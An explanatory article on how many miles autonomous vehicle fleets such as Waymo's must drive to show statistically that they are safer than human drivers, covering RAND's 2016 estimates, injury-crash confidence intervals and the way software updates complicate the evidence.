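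Cars that drive well individually can still cause problems as a group. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. GSMinfo reports that the city's administration has since concluded that robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, and now keeps them away from large events.

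### How many miles would show that a fleet is safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet without a single death needs

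2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Each death raises the requirement.

| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed for the same conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Measuring the fatality rate itself takes much longer. A fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%, and would be involved in about 96 deaths over that distance.

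Two hundred million miles would therefore not have been enough even with a perfect record. Waymo's record also depends on whether it includes deaths in crashes its cars did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison.

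Less severe crashes are common enough to support firmer conclusions. Suppose human drivers would have had 500 injury crashes over Waymo's miles. A reduction of 82% leaves 90, and chance would typically change that number by no more than about 19 in either direction. The true reduction would then lie between about 78% and 86%. Serious crashes are rarer, so the estimate for them is less certain. If human drivers would have had 40, a 95% reduction leaves two, which is consistent with a true reduction anywhere from 82% to over 99%. The human baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because people report minor crashes less reliably than a company that must report every one. Even so, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers is strong.

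A fleet that avoids thousands of minor collisions seems likely to kill fewer people too, but that doesn't necessarily follow. Most deaths could come from a few kinds of event that rarely cause lesser injuries, such as driving at speed into a construction crew or a river, and the fleet could still be worse in those situations.

All these calculations also assume that the driving software stays the same, but Waymo changes it regularly, and the release of 20 August 2025 shows that a new version can fail at something an older one did correctly. Strictly, each version needs its own 275 million miles. To test one version over that distance at two million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for more than two and a half years, and could not fix the faults it found during that time.

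Tesla's cars cover 275 million miles in less than ten days, which would be fast enough to test every software version. But a person is at the wheel during those miles, so they can show only that the car and its driver are safe together.

Developers pool the miles driven by many software versions and rely on simulation and repeated tests to catch any version that is worse than the last. This is reasonable if most of what one version does well carries over to the next. In that case, the pooled record is good evidence about ordinary driving, which every version does often. It is much weaker evidence about rare situations such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane, where one software change can matter more than the previous hundred million miles.
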